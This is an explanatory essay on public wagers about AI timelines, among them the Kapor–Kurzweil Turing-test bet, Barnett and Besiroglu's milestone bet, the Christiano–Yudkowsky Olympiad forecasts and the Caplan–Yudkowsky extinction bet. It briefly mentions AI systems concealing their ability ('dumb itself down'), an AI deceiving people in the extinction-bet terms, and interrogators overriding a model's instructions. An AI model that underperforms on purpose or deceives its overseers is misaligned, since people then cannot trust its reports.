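# Holding public forecasts of transformative AI to account: wagers, public argument and disclosure

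## What a public forecast of transformative AI is, and how its author can be held to it

A forecast of transformative AI is a statement about when artificial intelligence will change the economy or human life as much as the industrial revolution did. Company heads, academics, investors and amateur forecasters publish these forecasts in interviews, essays, surveys and on prediction websites, and governments and investors plan around them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, report that some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years, while the latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, gave a median of 2047. Some of these forecasters will be badly wrong, and few of them stand to lose much if they are.

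### The terms

The phrase "transformative AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His definition doesn't include a way to measure the change, so each forecaster has to add one. Common choices, according to Sarma and colleagues, are a tenfold acceleration of economic growth and the automation of a substantial share of cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a different target, usually meaning a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, whether or not anyone is using it yet.

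A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. It is best given as probabilities over dates, because a single year leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. Suppose a forecaster gives arrival a 5% chance in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030, 6% in 2031, 5% in 2032 and 4% in 2033, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2028. Her median, the date by which she thinks arrival is 50% likely, is the end of 2033. Both are honest summaries of the same belief. But she thinks arrival by the end of 2028 is only 17% likely, so if a newspaper prints "2028" and the AI has not arrived by early 2029, that is only weak evidence against her forecast.

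A resolution criterion is the written rule for deciding whether a forecast or bet came true. A good one specifies the quantity, the source of the figures, the deadline and the person who rules on unclear cases. Nobody can measure "transformation" directly, so the criterion nearly always relies on a measurable proxy, such as GDP or the score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems). A proxy can change too early or too late. Scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of the benchmark's release, and test questions leak into training data, so a system may pass the test well before it has any effect elsewhere. GDP, by contrast, can respond late. The productivity gains from electricity appeared in American manufacturing as a whole two to four decades after factories first adopted it.

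### Why these forecasts escape checking

One difficulty is that the forecast dates are distant. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecast of AGI's arrival has resolved, so nobody has a track record on the event itself. Some forecasters have good records on short, well-specified questions, such as whether a system will reach a given score by the end of next year, but it is unknown whether that skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

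Vague terms make it just as hard to hold forecasters to their predictions. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 seem to disagree, yet both could be right. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, so a forecaster who never says which of the two she means is hard to prove wrong.

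Forecast dates also move. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions about AI and found that forecasters tended to place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were speaking, though the dataset was limited. Revising a date can be reasonable. The median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and anyone who had ignored the progress of those years would deserve less trust. Revision becomes a problem when forecasters stop mentioning the old date and give a new one without explaining what changed.

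Forecasts can also alter what they predict. A warning may move governments to act and so prevent the outcome it predicted, and its author can always claim that this happened, rightly or wrongly. If a forecast of human extinction comes true, no one will be left to collect on a bet or concede the argument.

### Wagers, public argument and disclosure

A wager requires two people to agree on terms in advance. The loser pays for being wrong, and anyone can look up the dated result later. But a wager covers only the proposition in the contract, and it reveals little about why either side holds its view.

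Public argument, meaning published reasoning, replies to critics and open revisions, shows the reasons behind a forecast, so it can reveal where two people's reasoning diverges. But the argument may never end. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. A forecaster who is wrong loses only reputation, and only if the audience remembers the claim.

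Disclosure covers shareholdings, employers, any limits an employer sets on what a person may say, and the probabilities the person actually holds. Its main use is to expose motive. People with money in AI companies may have reason to push prices on thinly traded prediction markets to influence how people talk about timelines. A financial interest does not show that a forecast is wrong, since the investor may have bought the shares because he believed the forecast. Disclosing a probability also lets anyone score it later.

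### The arithmetic of odds

Someone who stakes S to win W gains W if the event happens and loses S if it does not. If the event has probability p, the expected gain is pW − (1 − p)S. The bet breaks even on average when p = S/(S + W), which is called its implied probability.

Suppose Ana stakes $300 against Ben's $700 that an AI system will pass some agreed test by the end of 2036. The implied probability is 300/(300 + 700), or 30%. Ana thinks the chance is 45%, so her edge, the gap between her probability and the implied one, is 15 percentage points. Her expected gain is 0.45 × $700 − 0.55 × $300 = $150, which equals her edge multiplied by the $1,000 pot. Ben thinks the chance is 10%, so his edge is 20 points and he expects to gain $200. Both are happy to bet, as any two people should be when the implied probability falls between their own estimates.

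If both are betting to make money, an onlooker can infer from the bet that Ana's probability is above 30% and Ben's is below it, but not by how much. Ana might also decline the bet even though she believes her forecast, because of how long her money would be tied up. If she has to deposit her $300 for ten years in an account that pays nothing, she gives up about $144 that she could have earned at 4% interest, which is nearly all of her expected gain.

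### The tax on bullshit

The best-known case for betting on public claims is the economist Alex Tabarrok's *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012), written about a bet on that year's American presidential election involving the forecaster Nate Silver. *Bets and Beliefs*, a follow-up on Marginal Revolution, the blog Tabarrok shares with Tyler Cowen, explains the metaphor. People who talk loosely lose their bets more often, so they pay more of the tax. The tax also reduces the supply of loose talk, because people with money at risk think harder and say more exactly what they mean.

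Cowen was unconvinced. He held that people's real bets are their investments, careers and use of time, and that small personal wagers resemble loyalty to a sports team. Tabarrok replied that there are far more possible futures than assets to buy, so a portfolio can reveal at most a few coarse beliefs. He granted that bets can mislead too. The economist Noah Smith had once arranged bets with two people so that he could not lose, and those bets revealed nothing about what he thought. Cowen also feared that expecting people to bet would penalize ideas in general. Bryan Caplan, a colleague of both, conceded in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that the norm does penalize thinking out loud, but only for those who then refuse to back down under constructive criticism.

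Tabarrok's argument seems strongest on precision, because two people cannot settle a bet of any size unless they have fixed its terms. The claim that losing hurts is weaker when a well-paid forecaster risks a few hundred dollars. Tabarrok maintained that even small bets change what people say, and experimenters have tested this effect. Bets on AI also now reach six figures, as Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* shows.

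### What pundits paid for being wrong

The psychologist Philip Tetlock supplied the evidence that forecasts are unreliable when forecasters face no penalty for being wrong. For almost twenty years from the mid-1980s, he asked experts to forecast political and economic events. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, put the total at some 280 people and 28,000 predictions. In the basic design, as Collins describes it in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government gaining, holding or losing strength at the next election. The average expert barely beat a rule that gave each outcome one chance in three, and did worse than a simple extrapolation of the recent past. Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that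 events experts called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

Berkeley undergraduates did much worse than experts on the same kind of question, and experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who applied one big idea everywhere. The popular claim that experts know no more than dart-throwing chimps therefore goes too far.

How forecasters responded to their errors matters more for accountability. Those who had been wrong said that they had nearly been right, that theirs was the safer mistake, or that the questions covered too short a time. Collins notes that hardly anyone applied the "nearly right" defence to a rival. In a New Yorker review reproduced in Swanson's *Chimps (with training) Better at Forecasting* (2005), Louis Menand wrote that wrong experts are "rarely held accountable, and they rarely admit it". Television broadcasters made this worse by preferring confident guests,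 who on Tetlock's evidence forecast less well than hesitant ones.

Tetlock's volunteers were anonymous, so his study does not include any famous pundit's record. He told Big Think that we know virtually nothing about such records, because famous pundits virtually never make forecasts that anyone could prove false. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Gardner and Tetlock, repeated a reporter's account that a large media firm had dropped a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers did not care. Hanson thought bets were the simplest way to create a record that people would notice.

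### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich to bet on the price of raw materials. Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, expected a growing population to use up resources and drive prices up. Simon expected people to find new supplies and substitutes, so that prices would fall back. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put a notional $200 on each. If the inflation-adjusted price of the $1,000 basket rose over ten years, Simon would pay the difference; if it fell, Ehrlich would. The contract, dated 6 October 1980, had a clause voiding the bet if the United States was at war when it fell due, according to Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy in Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?*

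These terms set no fixed odds, so the bet had no implied probability. Ehrlich's side could lose at most the value of the basket, while Simon's possible loss was unlimited.

All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and the basket fell by 36%. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07 with a sheet of metal prices and no note, as Weeks (2014), in *The Bet*, recounts. (The cheque was in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices had risen by nearly 60%, which makes it worth about $360 in the money of 1980.)

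The bet's procedure is hard to fault. Both men committed to a precise claim, the loser paid, and people still cite the result. But it did little at the time to change the loser's mind. Meadows quotes Ehrlich as saying, "The bet doesn't mean anything." He still expected metal prices to rise eventually, and worried more about the planet's capacity to absorb human damage. Much later he admitted that he had not known enough economics to appreciate how markets push commodity prices down, according to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), which a friend wrote just after Ehrlich's death that March.

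His other complaint was about the proxy. When Simon pressed for a second bet, Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet on fifteen trends that they expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004, including carbon dioxide levels, air pollution in Asia and species loss. Simon refused, saying the trends were too remote from human welfare. Each man wanted to bet on the measure that mattered in his own theory, and they never made a second bet.

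Economists have since asked how the original bet would have gone in other decades. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, ran it over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99. Pooley and Tupy extended the data to 2019 and measured prices in hours of blue-collar pay instead of inflation-adjusted dollars, and found that Simon would have won 54.2% of 110 periods. In Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), Hannah Ritchie scored each metal separately, decade by decade, and got a roughly even split. She still sides with Simon, because real prices hardly changed over more than a century while output grew enormously, fortyfold for copper. In her view, both men had made claims about the long run, which ten years of prices did not test.

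Even these percentages rest on less evidence than they appear to, because ten-year periods that start one year apart share nine years of prices. Only ten periods that don't overlap fit between 1900 and 2008.

A single result should change a reader's confidence only a little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the basket gets cheaper in 60% of decades if Simon's theory is right and in 40% if Ehrlich's is. A reader who starts undecided should be 60% confident in Simon after his 1990 win. To pass 95%, she would need to see him win eight more such bets than he lost, which would take at least eighty years if the bets ran one after another. Betting on many things at once gathers evidence faster. Ross Emmett and Jace Grabowski, whose analysis Sex, Drugs and Economics (2022) summarises, argue that Simon should have proposed a basket of as many resources as possible, since five prices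 can easily move against the general trend by chance. By their reckoning, Ehrlich would have lost that bet in the 1980s too.

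## Wagers on what AI systems would be able to do

People who bet on AI have to write their own test, because nobody publishes a measure of machine intelligence comparable to the copper price that Simon and Ehrlich could look up. Much of the later argument is about whether the test was the right one. The tests in four well-known wagers from 2002 to 2024 were a conversation, a mixed list of benchmarks and practical tasks, a school mathematics contest, and a list of intellectual tasks.

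### Kapor and Kurzweil on the Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested judging machines by conversation. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if she cannot reliably pick it out. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass this test by 2029. It was the first wager on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's public register of long-term bets. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) set the stakes at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

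Long Bets accepts only even odds and pays no return on the money, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. The odds therefore imply a probability of 50%, however confident the two men were. At 4% interest, the $20,000 in stakes would have earned about $37,700 over the 27 years.

In KurzweilAI's *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argued that a computer has no body, senses or feelings, while people learn mostly from experience and never write most of it down. A machine that learned from scanned books would lack this knowledge, and a clever judge would identify the machine by asking about it. Kurzweil expected engineers to reverse-engineer the human brain, which would overcome this problem.

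Turing had not fixed how long the conversation should last or how expert the judges should be, so the two men had to. Under the rules in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), Kurzweil and Kapor (or their stand-ins) sit on a committee with a third member whom they choose together. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. A trial then runs as follows:

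- Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. Candidates may lie about themselves.
- Each judge says whether each candidate is human or machine. The computer must fool at least two of the three judges.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

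The computer has to pass both the verdict and the ranking, and the ranking is harder. Suppose a computer were indistinguishable from a person, and each judge guessed at random which of the four candidates was the computer. It would fool at least two judges 84% of the time but pass the ranking only somewhat more than half the time, so a perfect imitator could fail through bad luck alone. A session has at least three trials, which should help, but the rules let the committee decide how to combine their results.

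Jones and Bergen (2026) have since reported AI systems passing a Turing test, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each interrogator chatted for five minutes with one person and one AI system at the same time, then said which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a young, introverted character who used slang, interrogators chose it as the human 73% of the time. With the same instructions, they chose Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. Without the character, they chose GPT-4.5 36% of the time and Llama 38%. In a second experiment with 15-minute conversations, they chose OpenAI's newer GPT-5 59% of the time and Llama 56%.

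These results don't settle the bet. The longest conversation was an eighth of the length that the rules require, each interrogator compared the machine with one person instead of three, and the interrogators were students and paid online volunteers who mostly made small talk. Only 12% of the shorter games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests of an hour or more might be harder to pass. Their data offer weak support for this, since Llama's success rate among online volunteers fell from 65% at five minutes to 56% at fifteen, but a difference of that size could be chance.

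The same experiments do weaken Kapor's reasoning. He expected judges to expose the machine by asking about human experience, but those questions were among the least effective. People have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, and the models learned from it. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, and a judge with two hours would have time to try both.

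In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), Kurzweil says he expected about five years in which some people would claim that machines were passing the Turing test and others would not believe it, with general agreement by 2029. He did not claim a win in 2014, when the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. He posted a transcript and judged the program lacking, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport reports that people still disagree. Some think language models have passed and are intelligent, some accept that they have passed but not that they are intelligent, and some deny that they have passed.

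Nobody appears to have called a session under the bet's rules, so the wager is still open. Kurzweil or any committee member can call one early by paying for it, and the rules provide for a final one in 2029. Matthew Barnett (2020) asked on Metaculus whether a computer would pass the Kapor–Kurzweil test before 2030, and in 2025 forecasters put the chance at 85%.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's offer to people with short timelines

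Two years after posting that question, Barnett offered a bet of his own. In April 2022 a writer on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, put the chance above 30% that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years, and urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk, to sound the alarm. Barnett and his fellow AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu thought the estimate was far too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen in time.

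Anyone who disagreed could choose between two deadlines. For 1 January 2026 the odds were even, so a taker needed to think it more than 50% likely that at least two milestones would be met. For 1 January 2030 the taker had to stake three dollars to win one, which raised the threshold to 75%.

The table gives the milestones and what Barnett thought of each of them in hindsight.

| Milestone | What counted | Barnett's later view |
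|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects | More than 80% in every subject | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A very large training run | More than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Easily lost if computing power kept growing at its current pace for another 3.5 years |
| MATH, a benchmark of competition problems | More than 90% without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
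| APPS, a programming benchmark | More than 80% of the competition-level problems right at the first answer | Incorrect programs could pass its tests |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal | Gold was probably easier than he had believed |
| A robot that does the dishes | Under 1% errors, taking less than 120% of a person's time | Still probably right |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

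The terms were unusually detailed. For the training run, they specified which cloud companies' prices would count and how to adjust each year for falling hardware costs. There was no standing judge, and the bettors would settle a dispute about the robot by emailing the first author of the paper or video in question. Barnett still found mistakes later, including a careless choice of 2022 dollars in the inflation adjustment, and concluded that good bets on timelines are very hard to write.

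Two people accepted: Tomás B. took the 2026 bet, $500 against $500, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against $500. Barnett later said he was surprised that so few did, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could probably have seen that his predictions were poor. One reader pointed out that dozens of the forum's users with short timelines had seen the offer, and wondered whether what people said differed from what they believed. Barnett thought instead that most of them, like him, had not looked closely enough at the benchmarks to see how weak the benchmarks were.

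Critics mainly complained that the bet did not test the claim that had prompted it. The writer had put the probability of dangerous AI at about 30%, and someone who believed that could consistently decline a bet that required 75% confidence in a different proposition. One commenter questioned whether the milestones mattered, since an AI could rule every country on earth and still be unable to wash dishes. Another complained that the terms favoured the sceptics, because a person who expects catastrophe has little use for money in 2030, and a taker would lock up his stake for nearly eight years to gain 33%.

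Barnett replied that the milestones fell far short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give a couple of them much more than 30%. He said he would be baffled if AGI were close while machines still struggled with driving and word problems. His argument works for the mathematics and coding benchmarks, which an AI that could do research would surely pass. It is weaker for the robot and the car, because the original poster was imagining a system with extraordinary skill at software but not much better understanding of the physical world than AI had in 2022. A probability much higher than 30% could also still be below 75%, so the lack of takers for the 2030 bet was poor evidence against the post.

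Barnett and Besiroglu had also made their bet easy to lose. Suppose that each of the seven milestones had only a 25% chance of happening by 2026, independently of the rest. The chance of at least two happening would then be about 55%, so a sceptic who thought every milestone unlikely should still have expected to lose the even-odds bet. In practice, progress on different benchmarks tends to be correlated, which improves the sceptics' chances somewhat. Soon after making the 2030 bet, Barnett said that he would more likely than not lose it. This was consistent with taking the bet, because at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

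Barnett's prospects worsened within months. In mid-2022 a Google model called Minerva scored about 50% on MATH, where the previous record was 6.9%. Barnett downloaded the problems for the first time and found many that needed no ingenuity. He also learned that the old record belonged to a version of GPT-2, a small model even then, so nobody had made a serious attempt at the benchmark. He cut his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. In November he said he would probably lose.

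He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Although GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, he had not yet lost, because the bet required more than 80% in each of the 57 subjects. He conceded because he thought he was very likely to lose eventually, considered a win on a technicality uninteresting, and preferred settling then to spending years hearing people declare victory. He did not ask Besiroglu to concede too. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, without adding his reasons to the post, and both men paid.

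Conceding early has a precedent on Long Bets. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* recounts that Ted Seides gave up his ten-year bet with the investor Warren Buffett in May 2017, when he was plainly about to lose. An early concession tells the public sooner that a forecaster has changed his mind. It also gets the money to the winner sooner, which matters to someone who thinks the world may soon change beyond recognition. The drawback is that the bet is settled on a forecast of the result instead of the result itself. One of the winners therefore reserved the right to return the money if events turned out the other way. By the first deadline, AI systems had passed 90% on MATH and reached gold standard at the Olympiad, so Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost both bets anyway. The dishwashing and Tesla milestones were still unmet in 2025.

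After Barnett lost, one reader told him to accept the original claim, since the bet had failed to refute it. Barnett refused, and said that his timeline depended on the kind of AI in question. For a system that scores very highly on college exams, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025. For AI that radically transforms human life, it had moved from about 2070 to 2047, with a mode in the mid-2030s. Barnett's response is easier to defend than Ehrlich's dismissal of his own lost bet, because Barnett moved his date for transformative AI by more than twenty years, and because when he accepted the bets in 2022 he had already written that there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy.

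### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the Mathematical Olympiad

Barnett and Besiroglu took their criteria for the Olympiad from an earlier disagreement. In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects advanced AI to destroy humanity, held a long written debate with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected a fairly smooth acceleration, with large and visible economic effects well before AI could take over. Yudkowsky thought AI might have little effect on the economy until shortly before it destroyed humanity.

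Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything to bet on. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, or the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the world was about to end. They needed a question that would resolve within a few years and on which their expectations differed.

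Christiano and Yudkowsky found a concrete disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which secondary-school students attempt six problems worth seven points each. Christiano wrote up their positions in February 2022. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI system would win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, if the system had to exist before the contest and work within its time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of this by the end of 2025. An existing challenge required the system to be open source, but they dropped that condition because a company might have the ability and keep its program private. Neither man put up money, and they named no judge.

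Christiano separately gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. To avoid a later argument about which problem was hardest, he set a rule. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, problem 3 would count instead.

The rule mattered in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one point short of gold, and solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under the rule, problem 3 was the one that counted, and the systems did not solve it. They also took up to three days on some solutions, far longer than the contest allows.

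In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal standard, as AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score. Both solved the first five problems within the time limit and failed on problem 6, a combinatorics problem that counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule. So the event to which Yudkowsky had given the higher probability happened, and the one to which Christiano had given 4% did not. (Entrants in a 2022 forecasting tournament had thought gold unlikely too.)

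Yudkowsky did better on the gold medal, but one event is weak evidence for choosing between forecasts of 8% and 16%. Both men thought gold was unlikely. Taking those figures at face value, the result was twice as likely under Yudkowsky's forecast as under Christiano's. A reader who began with equal trust in both forecasts would now be about 67% confident that Yudkowsky's was the better one. Passing 95% would take five such results in a row.

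If no system had won gold, she would have learned even less. Christiano's figures gave that outcome a probability of 92% and Yudkowsky's gave it 84%, so her trust in Christiano would have risen only from 50% to 52%. Christiano would need about eight such results to offset one gold medal. The question could produce substantial evidence only if a system won gold, which neither man expected. A cash bet would have offered each man only a small expected gain for the same reason. At an implied probability of 12%, halfway between their figures, each would have had an edge of four percentage points and expected to gain $4 on a pot of $100.

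The result is even weaker evidence about the original debate. Neither number followed from a theory of how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano had guessed how difficult Olympiad problems would be, and in hindsight he may have overestimated it, a possibility Barnett credited to the researcher Daniel Paleka. Progress toward gold also looked rather gradual, with a near miss in 2024 and a clear success a year later. Someone who believes in smooth progress could have predicted that, and Yudkowsky's 16% did not depend on a sudden leap.

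### Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks

The most recent of the four bets has the longest odds. It is between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI for six years until October 2024 and expects rapid progress. On 30 December 2024 they agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

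The odds imply a 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, chance that Brundage wins. He should want to be more confident than that, while Marcus need only think the chance is lower. The two men added a note saying that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and that readers should infer nothing from them about Marcus's.

Under a second clause, both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so $22,000 goes to charity in any case and the winner chooses where. Brundage's figure of 91% is right if he would have given $20,000 to his favourite charity anyway, because he then risks that charity's $20,000 to gain it another $2,000. If he also approves of Marcus's charity, losing matters less to him and he could sensibly accept the bet with lower confidence.

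A week after the bet was announced, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. At that probability, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,000.

Marcus had proposed most of the tasks before, and at least two come from the bet he offered Elon Musk in 2022 (Marcus and Wadhwa 2022). The two bettors left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on advances in robotics. No judge has ruled on any of the ten tasks, so the right-hand column gives estimates based on what AI systems can generally do.

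| Task | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and the characters' motives | Probably met, with humour the likeliest point of dispute |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Met |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Probably met, if the system checks its facts against sources |
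| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Uncertain, because "almost any" takes in fast action games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Probably met, if the system looks up every citation |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Met for length, arguable for "bug-free" |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Open |
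| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Open |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Open, with the best case coming from mathematics |
| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Probably met |

Three of the ten tasks require work of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel calibre. Brundage needs AI to pass eight tasks, so it must pass at least one of these three, and if it passes only one, it must also pass all seven of the others. Suppose he is 95% sure of each of those seven, and that they are independent. His chance of getting all seven is then about 70%, well short of the 91% he needs. One reader of the announcement told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal, since the three hardest tasks went beyond what most people mean by AGI.

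The science task may decide the bet. AI systems have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, a prospect that looked remote when the two men agreed their terms. Marcus could argue that there is no Nobel prize in mathematics, that a proof of an old conjecture does not shift a paradigm, or that people chose the problem and set up the work. Brundage could reply that the word "calibre" refers to the quality of the work, not to winning a prize. Both readings are reasonable, and the terms do not specify which one applies.

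The bet's terms leave much to the judges, whom Marcus and Brundage are to choose by mutual agreement. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They may also rule that a task is feasible even though nobody has built a system for it, as long as success would take no more than roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of effort. This is meant to keep AI from failing a task merely because nobody could make money from it, but the judges may have to rule on a system that doesn't exist. They must also decide how much a system can be tailored to particular tasks before it stops counting as general, since ten separate programs for ten tasks would not qualify.

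Only the proof task has anything like an objective test. The mathematician Daniel Litt questioned its original wording and discussed it with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, and the bettors then softened it. The system must now convert 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics, and the papers may rely only on results that are already in computer-readable libraries or within easy reach of them. Even on this task, the judges have the final say. Brundage could win or lose the bet on the same evidence, depending on how generously the panel reads "Pulitzer-calibre".

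### Tests without transformation, and transformation without the tests

AI systems have already passed several of these tests without causing change on the scale of the industrial revolution. One reason is that the test was easier than its users thought. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH, and he would have noticed this if he had spent a day with the actual problems.

Another reason is that a test may not measure what people think it measures. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, interrogators mistook ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for a person 23% of the time. They mistook GPT-4o, a far more capable system, for a person only 21% of the time when it had no character to play. Some interrogators thought ELIZA was human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that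 the Turing test increasingly measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. Kapor and Kurzweil bet on the test because they thought it measured human-level intelligence, but a computer could now settle their bet without showing that it has such intelligence.

A system can also have the ability that a test measures and still change little for years, so a gold medal in mathematics does not show when larger effects will follow. Barnett's list of possible delays included regulation and war. Firms also need time to reorganise their work around a new tool, as American factories did with electric motors.

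Skeptics could also win these bets even if AI became transformative. An AI that took over most office work, or most research, might still break plates. It might also write dull screenplays, in which case Marcus could win his bet in the middle of an economic upheaval. Barnett and Besiroglu's rule against calculators would have disqualified a system for using an ordinary, useful tool. As Kurzweil said in the TWiT interview, a machine that far surpasses people would have to "dumb itself down" to pass a Turing test, because no human being could do four days' work in 40 seconds. If nobody builds a machine that pretends to be slow and ignorant, Kapor could win his bet in a world that looks much as Kurzweil predicted.

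A long list of tasks reduces the damage from any one bad item, but only if the items fail for different reasons. Four of Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones were written tests of the kind at which language models improved fastest, so a single technical advance could undermine all four. Marcus and Brundage tried to solve the problem of badly drafted tasks by using judges, who can go by what the bettors meant instead of the exact wording. Barnett and Besiroglu could not correct their tasks once they had accepted the money. The drawback of using judges is that neither Marcus nor Brundage can know in advance what will count as a win.

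## Wagers on human extinction, paid in advance

Marcus and Brundage can both expect to be alive when their bet is settled. Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if she is right. If she puts the probability of extinction at p, she expects to lose (1 − p)S on an ordinary bet with a stake of S, however high p is, so nobody learns what she believes if she refuses. The odds a sceptic offers are also uninformative, because he will never have to pay, whatever they are.

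An advance-payment bet is meant to fix this. The sceptic gives the believer money now, and she repays a larger sum on an agreed date if people are still alive. If she is right, she gets to use the money and never repays it.

Suppose he pays 1 unit now and she owes k units after T years. She expects to repay (1 − p)k. Money later is worth less to her than money now, so if she discounts it at a yearly rate d, the repayment costs her (1 − p)k/(1 + d)^T in today's money. She gains when that is less than the 1 unit she received:

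(1 − p)k < (1 + d)^T

With k = 2, T = 3.5 years and d = 5%, the right-hand side is about 1.19, so she gains only if she thinks extinction is more than 41% likely. At 60%, she would expect to gain about 33 cents on every euro. This assumes that she spends the money before the due date, because she gains nothing from being right if she leaves it in the bank.

### Caplan and Yudkowsky

The best-known bet of this kind is between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan, who at the time had a perfect record in public bets. In January 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned" AI (roughly, AI that nobody controls and does not pursue human goals) ends the world before 1 January 2030.

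Under the terms, the world has not ended as long as any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. Caplan wins if someone deliberately ends the world using an AI they control. If everything looks normal in 2030, the bettors will ignore the possibility that they live in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving them. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes over the debt, provided the inheritance is worth more than $200.

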